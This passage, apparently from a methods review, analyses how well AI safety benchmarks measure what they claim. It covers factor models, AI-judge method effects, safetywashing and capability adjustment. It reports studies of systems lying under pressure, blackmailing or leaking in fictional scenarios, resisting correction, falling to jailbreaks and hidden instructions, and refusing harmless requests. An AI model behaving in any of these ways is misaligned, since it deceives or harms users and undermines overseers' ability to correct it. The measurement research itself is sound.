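The correlations may also change over time. Across the 53 systems that Desai and colleagues tested, refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.42 with benchmarks of answering harmless requests. The average is −0.51 for systems released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. With only about 26 systems in each half, the difference could be due to chance. But if developers are learning to reduce needless refusals without weakening necessary ones, reversing a benchmark's scores to make a composite coherent today could make it incoherent later.

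### Benchmarks with the same label

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give very similar results, but many safety benchmarks that share a label do not. Desai and colleagues began with 56 benchmarks. They dropped four on which the best systems scored little better than the median system, and four whose rankings depended on whether systems followed the answer format. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure.

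Among benchmarks with the same label, capability benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other than safety benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average. Within the refusal, bias and unsafe-text detection groups, correlations were often close to zero or negative. The gap in correlation between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.38 among newer systems and 0.21 among older ones, so old and weak systems don't explain it.

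In a second test, Desai and colleagues used the answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and fitted two IRT models to the rest. One model had a single trait per system for both benchmarks, and the other had a separate trait for each benchmark. They compared the models by AUC, the measure of held-out accuracy from the previous section. The table shows how much AUC rises with separate traits.

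| Pair of benchmarks | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both answering harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one answering harmless requests | 0.062 |
| *All capability pairs with the same label* | 0.012 |
| *All safety pairs with the same label* | 0.032 |

Separate traits help more for safety benchmarks, but the improvement is still modest. The models also assume that every item discriminates equally well, an assumption that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected for all eight of their benchmarks.

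For the last of the specific pairs, refusal and answering harmless requests, a large rise in AUC could mean either that there are two traits or that one trait has opposite effects, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' refusal-strictness factor does. The result is ambiguous because a model with one shared trait can only predict that systems good on one benchmark are good on the other. Desai and colleagues noted this limit and reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks.

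Weak agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, since the parts of an index, like those of the Apgar score, need not correlate.

They also tested whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label by comparing each benchmark's average correlation with another group to its average correlation with its own, ignoring signs. For BBQ accuracy, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning group than with its own (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

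DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, behaved more like a knowledge test, with a statistic of 0.14. Systems predict whether a person with a given age, education, race and sex earns more than $50,000, and lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. A system that knows more about existing inequality may therefore score worse. As a check, Desai and colleagues applied the same statistical test to OR-Bench's harmless requests, which clearly belonged with their own group.

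The BBQ result fits the earlier finding by Burnell and colleagues that BBQ loads on a reasoning factor. But bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that almost any strong correlation between BBQ and another group of benchmarks would be higher than BBQ's correlation with other bias benchmarks. In this test, BBQ accuracy ranks systems much as reasoning benchmarks do, but prejudice may still affect the score.

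### Shared judges and formats

Benchmarks may also agree because they score answers in the same way. Desai and colleagues tested this on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and AI judge), sharing a format raised the correlation by 0.28 and sharing a concept raised it by 0.14. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, sharing a format raised the correlation by 0.53 and sharing a concept lowered it by 0.06.

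This is weaker evidence for a format effect than it appears. In this comparison, every benchmark with an AI judge tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge, so the pairs that share an AI judge are almost the same as the pairs that both test refusal. The comparison also attributes the strong correlations between reasoning and comprehension benchmarks to format, because these benchmarks test different concepts but all lack an AI judge. The one refusal benchmark without an AI judge is multiple-choice, and it groups with other multiple-choice tests. This supports a format effect, but it is only one benchmark.

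Replacing the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks barely changed the results, so biases specific to one judge are unlikely to explain them. The two judges could still share biases.

A comparison of bias benchmarks is more convincing. A benchmark that measures gender bias should agree with other tests of gender bias. Instead, scores for race and gender from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. A system prejudiced about race may well be prejudiced about gender too, but that wouldn't explain why two tests of gender bias disagree.

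Combining every set of prompts with every scorer is the best way to separate their effects. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* for five benchmarks of harmful requests and 13 open systems. Each system answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answer. The median standard deviation of a system's rate of unsafe answers was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more than prompts for only eight of the 13 systems, so they call the result suggestive.

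On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between 12 and 45 per cent of the same answers unsafe. The scorers often disagreed about answers to a question on how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only instructions that a person could follow.

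Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied Campbell and Fiske's approach, treating types of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each type of harm, they compared how closely its scores agreed across different benchmarks with how closely they agreed with scores for other harms on the same benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
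| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten types passed, all by small margins. Privacy rankings reflect the choice of benchmark more than they reflect privacy. The high figures for other types are partly due to the panel, which includes three systems altered to remove their refusals. Such systems rank near the bottom on almost any test, which raises all the correlations.

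### Method factors

A structural equation model can include the effect of a judge or format as a latent variable of its own, called a method factor. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the standard version, in which each score depends on a trait and a method. Leaving out the constants, it is

y = Λ_T T + Λ_M M + ε

Here T holds the traits, M holds the method factors, and each has its own table of loadings. If traits, methods and residuals are unrelated to one another, the predicted variances and covariances are

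Σ = Λ_TΨ_TΛ_Tᵀ + Λ_MΨ_MΛ_Mᵀ + Θ

where Ψ_T and Ψ_M (psi) hold the variances and covariances of the traits and of the methods.

Suppose refusal and honesty are unrelated traits, and two unrelated judges score the benchmarks. Each benchmark loads 0.7 on its trait and 0.5 on its judge's factor, which represents how favourably that judge scores a system's style of reply.

| Pair of benchmarks | Calculation | Correlation |
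|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same judge | 0.7² + 0.5² | 0.74 |
| Same trait, different judges | 0.7² | 0.49 |
| Different traits, same judge | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Different traits, different judges | 0 | 0 |

If each judge scores benchmarks of both traits, all four correlations appear in the data. A model with only the two traits can't reproduce them, because it predicts the same correlation for the first two rows. The analyst can see from the poor fit that something is wrong with the model.

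If one judge scores everything, only the first and third rows appear. A model with two correlated traits and no method factor then fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.34 between the traits. That correlation comes entirely from the shared judge, but the analyst would attribute it to something refusal and honesty have in common, perhaps a general disposition to be safe.

If one judge scores all the refusal benchmarks and the other scores all the honesty benchmarks, only the first and last rows appear. The model again fits perfectly. This time the correlation between the traits is correctly zero, but the loadings are still 0.86, so the traits seem to account for 74 per cent of each benchmark's variance when they actually account for 49 per cent.

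Researchers can instead replace the method factor with residual correlations between benchmarks that share a judge. This doesn't assume that the judge affects every benchmark through one common tendency, but it needs more parameters. Six benchmarks with the same judge need 15 correlations, one for each pair, while a method factor needs only six loadings.

Method factors are often hard to estimate. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* warns that models with correlated methods often fail to converge or give results that are hard to interpret. It adds that analysts usually assume traits and methods are unrelated because the assumption is convenient, not because it is plausible. The assumption could easily fail for AI systems, since a system that refuses often may also use stock phrases that a scorer recognises easily. In simulations,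 *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* found that whole sets of method loadings often became statistically insignificant when the model didn't match how the data were generated.

A method factor sometimes makes little difference. When *Comparing time focus with time importance for measuring future time perspectives* added one to a model of questionnaire answers, CFI rose from 0.964 to 0.972, but the trait loadings and the correlations between traits hardly changed.

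In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the factors overlap almost completely with the scoring methods. All four benchmarks on the refusal-strictness factor use AI judges, and both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor use string matching. Scoring alone is unlikely to explain the refusal-strictness factor, since HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use different judges and still correlate at 0.89. The contextual-harm factor is more doubtful. Its two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, correlate at 0.58, and the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. If the two benchmarks reflect only the contextual-harm factor, strictness accounts for about 0.65² × 0.58 = 0.25 of the 0.58. The other 0.33 could come from sensitivity to context or from string matching, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

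Fonseca Rivera and colleagues defend the factor by pointing out that the pair doesn't share the other refusal benchmarks' trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. This is good evidence that the pair isn't just two more measures of strictness, but it doesn't show that they share a sensitivity to contextual harm. Rescoring both benchmarks with an AI judge would help test this, because a factor caused by string matching should then disappear.

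A shared judge may also explain the clearest evidence for a general safety factor. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 systems on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as deception, manipulation and resistance to correction. About 95 per cent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60 per cent of the variance, and the second 8 per cent. The paper concludes that alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, acts as a single construct.

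One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every scenario. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on 50 scenarios, but it often gave different reasons from the human raters. Even a modest preference for some systems' style would raise all 37 scores for those systems. The mix of systems tested may matter too. Closed systems scored 0.65 points higher than open ones on a five-point scale, and a difference like that between two groups makes behaviours correlate even if they are unrelated within each group. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers might be working on all the behaviours together.

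Their sample size also makes narrower factors hard to find. In random data of the same size, the first component would sometimes explain as much as 14 per cent of the variance, so a real second factor would have to be large to stand out.

### Modelling a published composite

Both large studies found that safety benchmarks don't all measure one trait, and that systems that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, while Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among refusal benchmarks in general. These results may not conflict, because the second set of benchmarks is broader and includes jailbreaks and a multiple-choice test. Desai and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test and classed it as knowledge, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had systems write their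 answers and found that it helped define a separate truthfulness factor. The format may have changed what TruthfulQA measured.

Neither study fits a full structural equation model to a published composite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled their own suite, and their exploratory analysis does not link the factors to causes or outcomes. Desai and colleagues compare benchmarks in pairs and groups without fitting a factor model to the whole set. Their 53 systems would be too few to fit one well to 48 benchmarks. By contrast, Hardy and colleagues had thousands of systems for their confirmatory models of capability benchmarks.

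No other study appears to have modelled a whole published safety composite either. The closest, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), used data from 81 systems to examine whether the four benchmarks of harmful behaviour in HELM Safety measure a single tendency to refuse. On three of them, including the harmful part of XSTest, systems passed between 92 and 94 per cent of the items, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 per cent, was usable.

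Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 of HarmBench's 400 items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They compared how well one-factor models and a three-factor model, with one factor for each kind of request, predicted hidden answers. The best one-factor model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 72 per cent, and the three-factor model gave it 77 per cent. The three-factor model predicted the answers better in all five random splits of the data.

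The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlates with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the system memorised it in training and much less on whether the system classifies the request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, separating the other two kinds of request raised the typical probability only from 75 to 76 per cent. The copyright items therefore seem to account for most of the departure from a single factor.

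Even that small improvement may overstate the two-factor model's advantage. The comparison used a one-factor model with a separate discrimination for each item. On the full set of items, that kind of model had predicted worse than a simpler one with equal discriminations, which suggests that the software estimated it poorly. Refusal of direct and contextual requests could therefore be close to a single trait.

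Mixing the three kinds of request can also distort comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic systems with the same estimated refusal ability had different pass rates on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched systems separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. They caution that separate matching could hide real differences.

These results matter for the whole composite because HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in HELM Safety scores, at least among the six systems in the earlier table. About a quarter of HarmBench items concern copyright, so a system's safety ranking may depend partly on how much copyrighted text it can reproduce.

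A full model of HELM Safety would need more than additional systems, because the same two judges grade all four benchmarks of harmful behaviour. BBQ, the only benchmark without a judge, tests something else. A factor shared by the four harmful-behaviour benchmarks could reflect readiness to refuse, a style of reply that both judges favour, or both. Separating these explanations would require grading the same replies with other scorers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did.

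## Separating safety from general capability

Safety benchmarks can share a dependence on general capability, as well as on readiness to refuse and a style that judges favour. A composite of such benchmarks will tend to rise as developers release more capable systems, even if nobody works on safety. Suppose a composite averages five benchmarks that each load 0.4 on capability and have nothing else in common. A system that becomes one standard deviation more capable, and doesn't otherwise change, will on average gain 0.4 standard deviations on each benchmark. The average of the five varies less between systems than a single benchmark does, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the composite rises by 0.7 of its own standard deviations, enough to move a typical system ahead of three-quarters of its panel.

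### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the problem of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They standardised the scores of 26 chat systems on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. Each system's position on that component was its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer.

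| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Bias, when the passage contains the answer | BBQ, clear questions | 0.77 |
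| Discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Bias, when the passage leaves the answer open | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

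The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low. They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. Scores on tests of what a system knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not, though they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring.

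Calibration, how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how capability can get into a score. Suppose one system is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and since lower is better, the more accurate system gets the better score. Across chat systems, Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. Ren and colleagues prefer measures of calibration error alone because they leave accuracy out by design. The alternative is a norm of comparing only systems of equal capability, but they found that researchers tend to drop such norms.

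Greater capability can also lower a composite safety score. On WMDP, wrong answers to questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks raise the safety score, so knowledgeable systems do worse almost by definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) averages two inverted knowledge scores with two refusal rates. If a system's accuracy on both knowledge tests rises from 50 to 80 per cent and its refusal rates stay the same, the composite falls by 0.15. The most capable systems often scored lower on the composite, and the formula alone would produce some of this pattern. Hazardous knowledge and refusal looked unrelated when plotted separately.

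A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. If a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.7 with capability but a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.38, which counts as low under the 0.40 cutoff. That cutoff is also imprecise with 26 systems, since the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0 to 0.7. The systems in the panel ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to enlarge correlations with capability. The same benchmarks might correlate less with capability among this year's leading systems.

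### What later studies found

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a system that doesn't know the truth from one that knows it and says something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from the same group, separates these cases. Each system answers a question several times under neutral prompts and once under pressure to lie. The answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the system's consistent neutral answers. Across 27 systems, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty.

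Part of the −0.60 may come from the scoring, because a system whose neutral answers are inconsistent can't count as lying, and smaller systems are inconsistent more often. The contrast with accuracy is still large, and it supports the earlier suspicion that "truthfulness" benchmarks mostly measured knowledge. The two halves of BBQ fit the same pattern, as does Desai and colleagues' finding that BBQ accuracy ranks systems in much the same order as reasoning benchmarks do.

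Scores on other tests of behaviour show little connection with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined systems are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses human rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable systems were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

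The results for robustness are more mixed. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tests ten systems by disturbing the conditions under which agents work. On average, the three most capable systems lost less than half as much performance as the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are only one point apart on a capability index, and their losses on one of the two benchmarks differed more than tenfold.

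### Three causal structures

A correlation between capability and a safety score can arise in at least three ways, and adjusting for capability does something different in each.

| Causal structure | Example | What remains after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → score | A careful reader answers BBQ questions correctly, whatever its prejudices | The part of the score that reflects bias |
| Capability → safety → score | A system that knows more medicine gives less dangerous advice | Only the safety that doesn't depend on knowledge |
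| Capability ← developer effort → safety | A well-funded developer invests in both | A comparison between systems of equal capability |

In the first structure, capability contaminates the score, and removing it makes the score a better measure of safety. In the second, capability is a legitimate part of safety. Removing it would take away something a hospital wants, and a system that gave bad advice because it lacked knowledge could look as safe as a competent one.

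The third is harder because the right adjustment depends on the question. To find out whether making a system more capable makes it safer, we need to adjust for the developer's effort, which nobody has measured. Effort is also a confounder when we test whether a safety score predicts incidents, since a careful developer may also monitor its systems better after release. Adjusting for capability then helps only to the extent that capability reflects effort.

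Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, use causal diagrams to show when to adjust for a variable. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new training method raises a safety score. If developers mostly use the method on their most capable systems, and capability raises the score anyway, capability is a common cause of the method's use and the score, so the evaluator should adjust for it. Suppose instead that the method raises the score only by improving comprehension. If it raises comprehension by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of comprehension raises the score by 0.6, the method's effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adjusting for comprehension would reduce the estimate to zero.

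Adjusting for a variable can even create a correlation. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* warns against controlling for a collider, a variable that both variables of interest influence. Chatbot Arena ratings could be a collider if users reward capable replies and punish refusals. If two systems had the same rating, the one that refused more would then have to be more capable to offset the penalty. An analyst who adjusted for the rating would therefore find that capability and refusal were correlated, even if they were unrelated overall. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* makes the general point that a badly chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than using no control.

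### Regressing safety on capability

In a structural equation model, the analyst gives capability and safety each their own benchmarks and then regresses one latent variable on the other:

η_safety = β η_capability + ζ

Here β is the effect of capability on safety, and ζ is the part of safety that capability doesn't predict. If both latent variables have a variance of 1 and β is 0.7, capability accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in safety. A system at 1.0 on capability and 0.9 on safety has a ζ of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Another at −1.0 on capability and 0 on safety has a ζ of 0 − (−0.7) = 0.7. The first system is safer, but the second exceeds the safety predicted from its capability by a wider margin.

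The model can also include a direct effect of capability on a single benchmark. Suppose the effect of capability on safety (β) is 0.5 and BBQ has a loading of 0.6 on safety. If capability affects BBQ only through safety, the two should correlate at 0.30. If they correlate at 0.60, a direct arrow from capability to BBQ accounts for the remaining 0.30. Adding this arrow removes the contamination from BBQ without discarding the rest of the relationship between capability and safety.

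This works only if at least one safety benchmark has no direct arrow from capability. If the model lets capability affect all of them directly, the analyst can lower β and strengthen every direct arrow to compensate without changing the predictions. A good fit also doesn't show which causal structure is right, because a curved line representing shared developer effort fits exactly as well as an arrow from capability to safety.

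### Adjusting with an imperfect measure

Even when adjustment is the right choice, it removes only as much capability as the analyst has measured. Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.7 with capability, an outcome such as safe behaviour after release correlates at 0.6 with capability, and the score and the outcome have no other connection. They will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A partial correlation is supposed to remove this:

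partial r = (r_SO − r_SC r_OC) / √[(1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_OC²)]

S is the safety score, O the outcome and C capability. With a perfect measure of capability, the top line is 0.42 − 0.42 and the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. Now suppose the measure has a reliability of 0.7. Both correlations with it shrink by √0.7, to 0.59 and 0.50, and the formula gives

(0.42 − 0.29) / √(0.66 × 0.75) = 0.18

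Noise in the measure of capability can make the safety score appear to predict the outcome beyond capability when it doesn't. *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* derives the extreme case for gene data. Applied here, if the safety score and the outcome are both perfectly correlated with true capability, any noise in the capability measure, however small, leaves a false partial correlation of 1 between them.

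A larger panel makes the mistake more convincing because the false correlation of 0.18 is more likely to be statistically significant. At the 5 per cent level, it would be significant about 23 per cent of the time with 50 independent systems, about 72 per cent with 200 and about 98 per cent with 500.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left it at 0.33. A false effect appeared in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025)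 describes similar failures in a real survey and says that researchers still too often ignore them.

Structural equation modelling can correct the error because it estimates how noisy each indicator is. Westfall and Yarkoni compared it with ordinary regression using the personality scores of 604 adults. For three traits that two questionnaires are both meant to measure, ordinary regression often suggested that each questionnaire predicted behaviour independently of the other, while the structural equation models almost never did.

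With only one measure of capability, the analyst has to assume its reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values. In the example above, the partial correlation is zero if the analyst assumes the correct reliability of 0.7, 0.08 if they assume 0.8, and −0.14 if they assume 0.6. Reliability here also depends on how well the test measures the relevant capabilities, as well as how consistent its scores are. A knowledge test may give nearly the same result every time and still be a poor measure of the planning and tool use that affect an agent's behaviour.

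### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried to separate safety from capability in tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 systems from nine developers. In R-Judge, a system labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to hidden instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Only five systems completed AgentDojo, so most comparisons leave it out.

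A system can do well on R-Judge without telling safe from unsafe at all. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a system catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527 as the share of unsafe records, labelling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 systems with usable answers, although all five did distinguish between safe and unsafe records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97 per cent of the safe records but scored only 0.702. The correlation with capability also depends on the choice of score. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlates at 0.76 with F1 but at 0.16 with the share of safe records recognised.

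Low capability can also be mistaken for safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 0.89, although it was one of the weakest systems and recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records on R-Judge. On InjecAgent, it gave a valid response to 116 of 300 items. Its score is 12 per cent if the invalid responses count as successful attacks and 74 per cent if they count as safe.

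Among the 18 systems with both scores, AgentHarm scores and recognition of safe records on R-Judge had a rank correlation of +0.02. The correlation among the first seven systems was −0.64, which had suggested a trade-off. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of those sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as two unrelated scores would produce. The figure for all 18 systems is also unstable, since leaving out one developer can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

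They next compared the benchmarks with three outcomes from other tests: success at customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. They measured capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. To adjust for capability, they ranked the systems on every measure, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated the remainders.

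| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (safe records recognised), adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Across systems, capability correlated positively with performance on the tasks and negatively with performance in the blackmail and leak scenarios. The difference between the two correlations held up whichever system or developer Wang and colleagues left out. The negative correlation itself is less secure. It weakened to −0.16 when they enlarged the panel to 40 systems, and it was 0.07 among the 19 new ones. The estimates are too uncertain to show that newer systems differ from older ones.

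The only strong adjusted correlation is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Imperfect adjustment for capability is unlikely to explain it, because measured capability barely correlates with jailbreak resistance in this panel. Failed attempts at harmful tasks don't explain it either, since replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate still gives 0.67. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is only weak evidence about safety in general. The 95 per cent interval, from resampling whole developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. If the two systems without AgentHarm scores had both scored 0.90, the interval would include zero.

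The other adjusted figures don't rule out a relationship, because with 18 systems the study had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Wang and colleagues also tried a principal component analysis, but parallel analysis kept no components, so they make no claim about a latent safety factor.

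In their larger panel, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.99 for o3-mini to 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3 among systems with similar capability. More capable systems did better on this test at Anthropic and OpenAI but worse at Mistral and Qwen. Each developer contributed only four to eight systems, so the slope for any one developer is unreliable. Still, developers' training choices explain these differences more easily than a fixed effect of capability does.

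### When capability makes systems safer

One reply to the worry about safetywashing is that safety gains from capability are still gains. A patient who avoids a wrong dose benefits equally whether the system learned more medicine or its developer added a safeguard. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that safety rose consistently with size in the DeepSeek and Qwen-3 series, although beyond some point more capable systems could help too readily.

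Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They expect a safety property that tracks capability to improve as systems grow, and conclude that researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve. They object mainly to how credit and effort are allocated. They even count it in a safety technique's favour if it makes safety rise with scale. This is in tension with their advice to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. If developers made resistance to jailbreaks grow with capability, a good jailbreak benchmark would start to look like a capability test because the technique had worked.

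The reply fails when only the score improves, as when a system reads BBQ questions more carefully but is no less prejudiced. It also leaves out the harm a more capable system can do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may rightly count as less safe than GPT-2, which couldn't help anyone design a weapon. Suppose a new system complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests instead of 4 per cent, but each harmful answer is three times as damaging. Its refusal score improves, but the expected harm rises by half.

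Whether to adjust therefore depends on what the score is for. A hospital choosing a system will get that system's capability too, so it should compare unadjusted safety scores. In the regression example, it should prefer the first system, which scores 0.9 on safety against the second's 0. A regulator who wants to know whose safety training works better would learn more from the second system, which is much safer than its capability predicts.

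## Why latent traits of AI systems are hard to identify

Adjusting a safety score for capability works only if the traits in the statistical model are real. Psychologists developed such models for human test-takers, who are separate individuals and usually haven't practised the exact questions. AI systems often break these assumptions, so a statistical model can fit their scores well without describing a stable trait of any of them.

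### Related systems

Standard errors and fit tests treat each system as an independent draw from some population, but developers make many systems by modifying a base model, which has had only its initial, general training. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), merge two fine-tuned versions by combining their parameters, or store the parameters less precisely to save memory. The panel therefore contains many near-copies and far fewer independent systems than its size suggests, a problem Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication.

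On the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 332 of the 4,576 systems are versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-14B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 systems, 36 of which came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two entries in their catalogue appeared to be the same system under different names.

Suppose a panel has 200 systems in 20 families of 10. Two benchmarks are unrelated, and differences between families account for 60 per cent of the variance on each. For estimating their correlation, the effective number of systems is

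effective N = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂]

Here m is the family size, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of variance that lie between families. The result is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.36) = 47. The typical error in the correlation is therefore about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for 200 independent systems. An analyst who ignored the families would treat a chance correlation of 0.2 as significant.

Desai and colleagues resampled whole families, which corrects the margin of error but does not change the estimate. Another method is to add a random effect, a term that shifts every member of a group up or down together. Hardy and colleagues did this, grouping systems by the person or organisation that uploaded them. In a separate analysis of the leaderboard scores, these contributors accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 per cent for the systems' architecture and 2 per cent for their type of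 tuning.

However, grouping models by contributor treats two people's versions of the same base model as unrelated. Hardy and colleagues also left the random effect out of their comparison of six factor structures, so that comparison's significance tests probably overstate the evidence.

A multilevel factor model goes further by splitting the covariances in two:

Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

The analyst then fits one factor structure to the variation between families and another to the variation within them. Suppose refusal and truthfulness correlate at 0.5 between families, because some developers work harder on both, and at −0.3 among versions of the same base model. If each part contributes half the variance, the overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10. An ordinary factor model would make the two traits look almost unrelated, which is wrong at both levels. The multilevel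 model avoids this error, but with 20 families it estimates the between-family part from only 20 observations.

### Differences between systems and mechanisms inside them

A factor describes differences between the systems in a panel. If every system were equally ready to refuse harmful requests, the panel would show no refusal factor, although each system would still have some readiness to refuse. A factor also need not match any mechanism inside a single system. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, for example, but each person makes more mistakes when they speed up. The reasoning factor that Burnell and colleagues found comes from differences between 29 systems, so it doesn't show that any of them has a separate component for reasoning.

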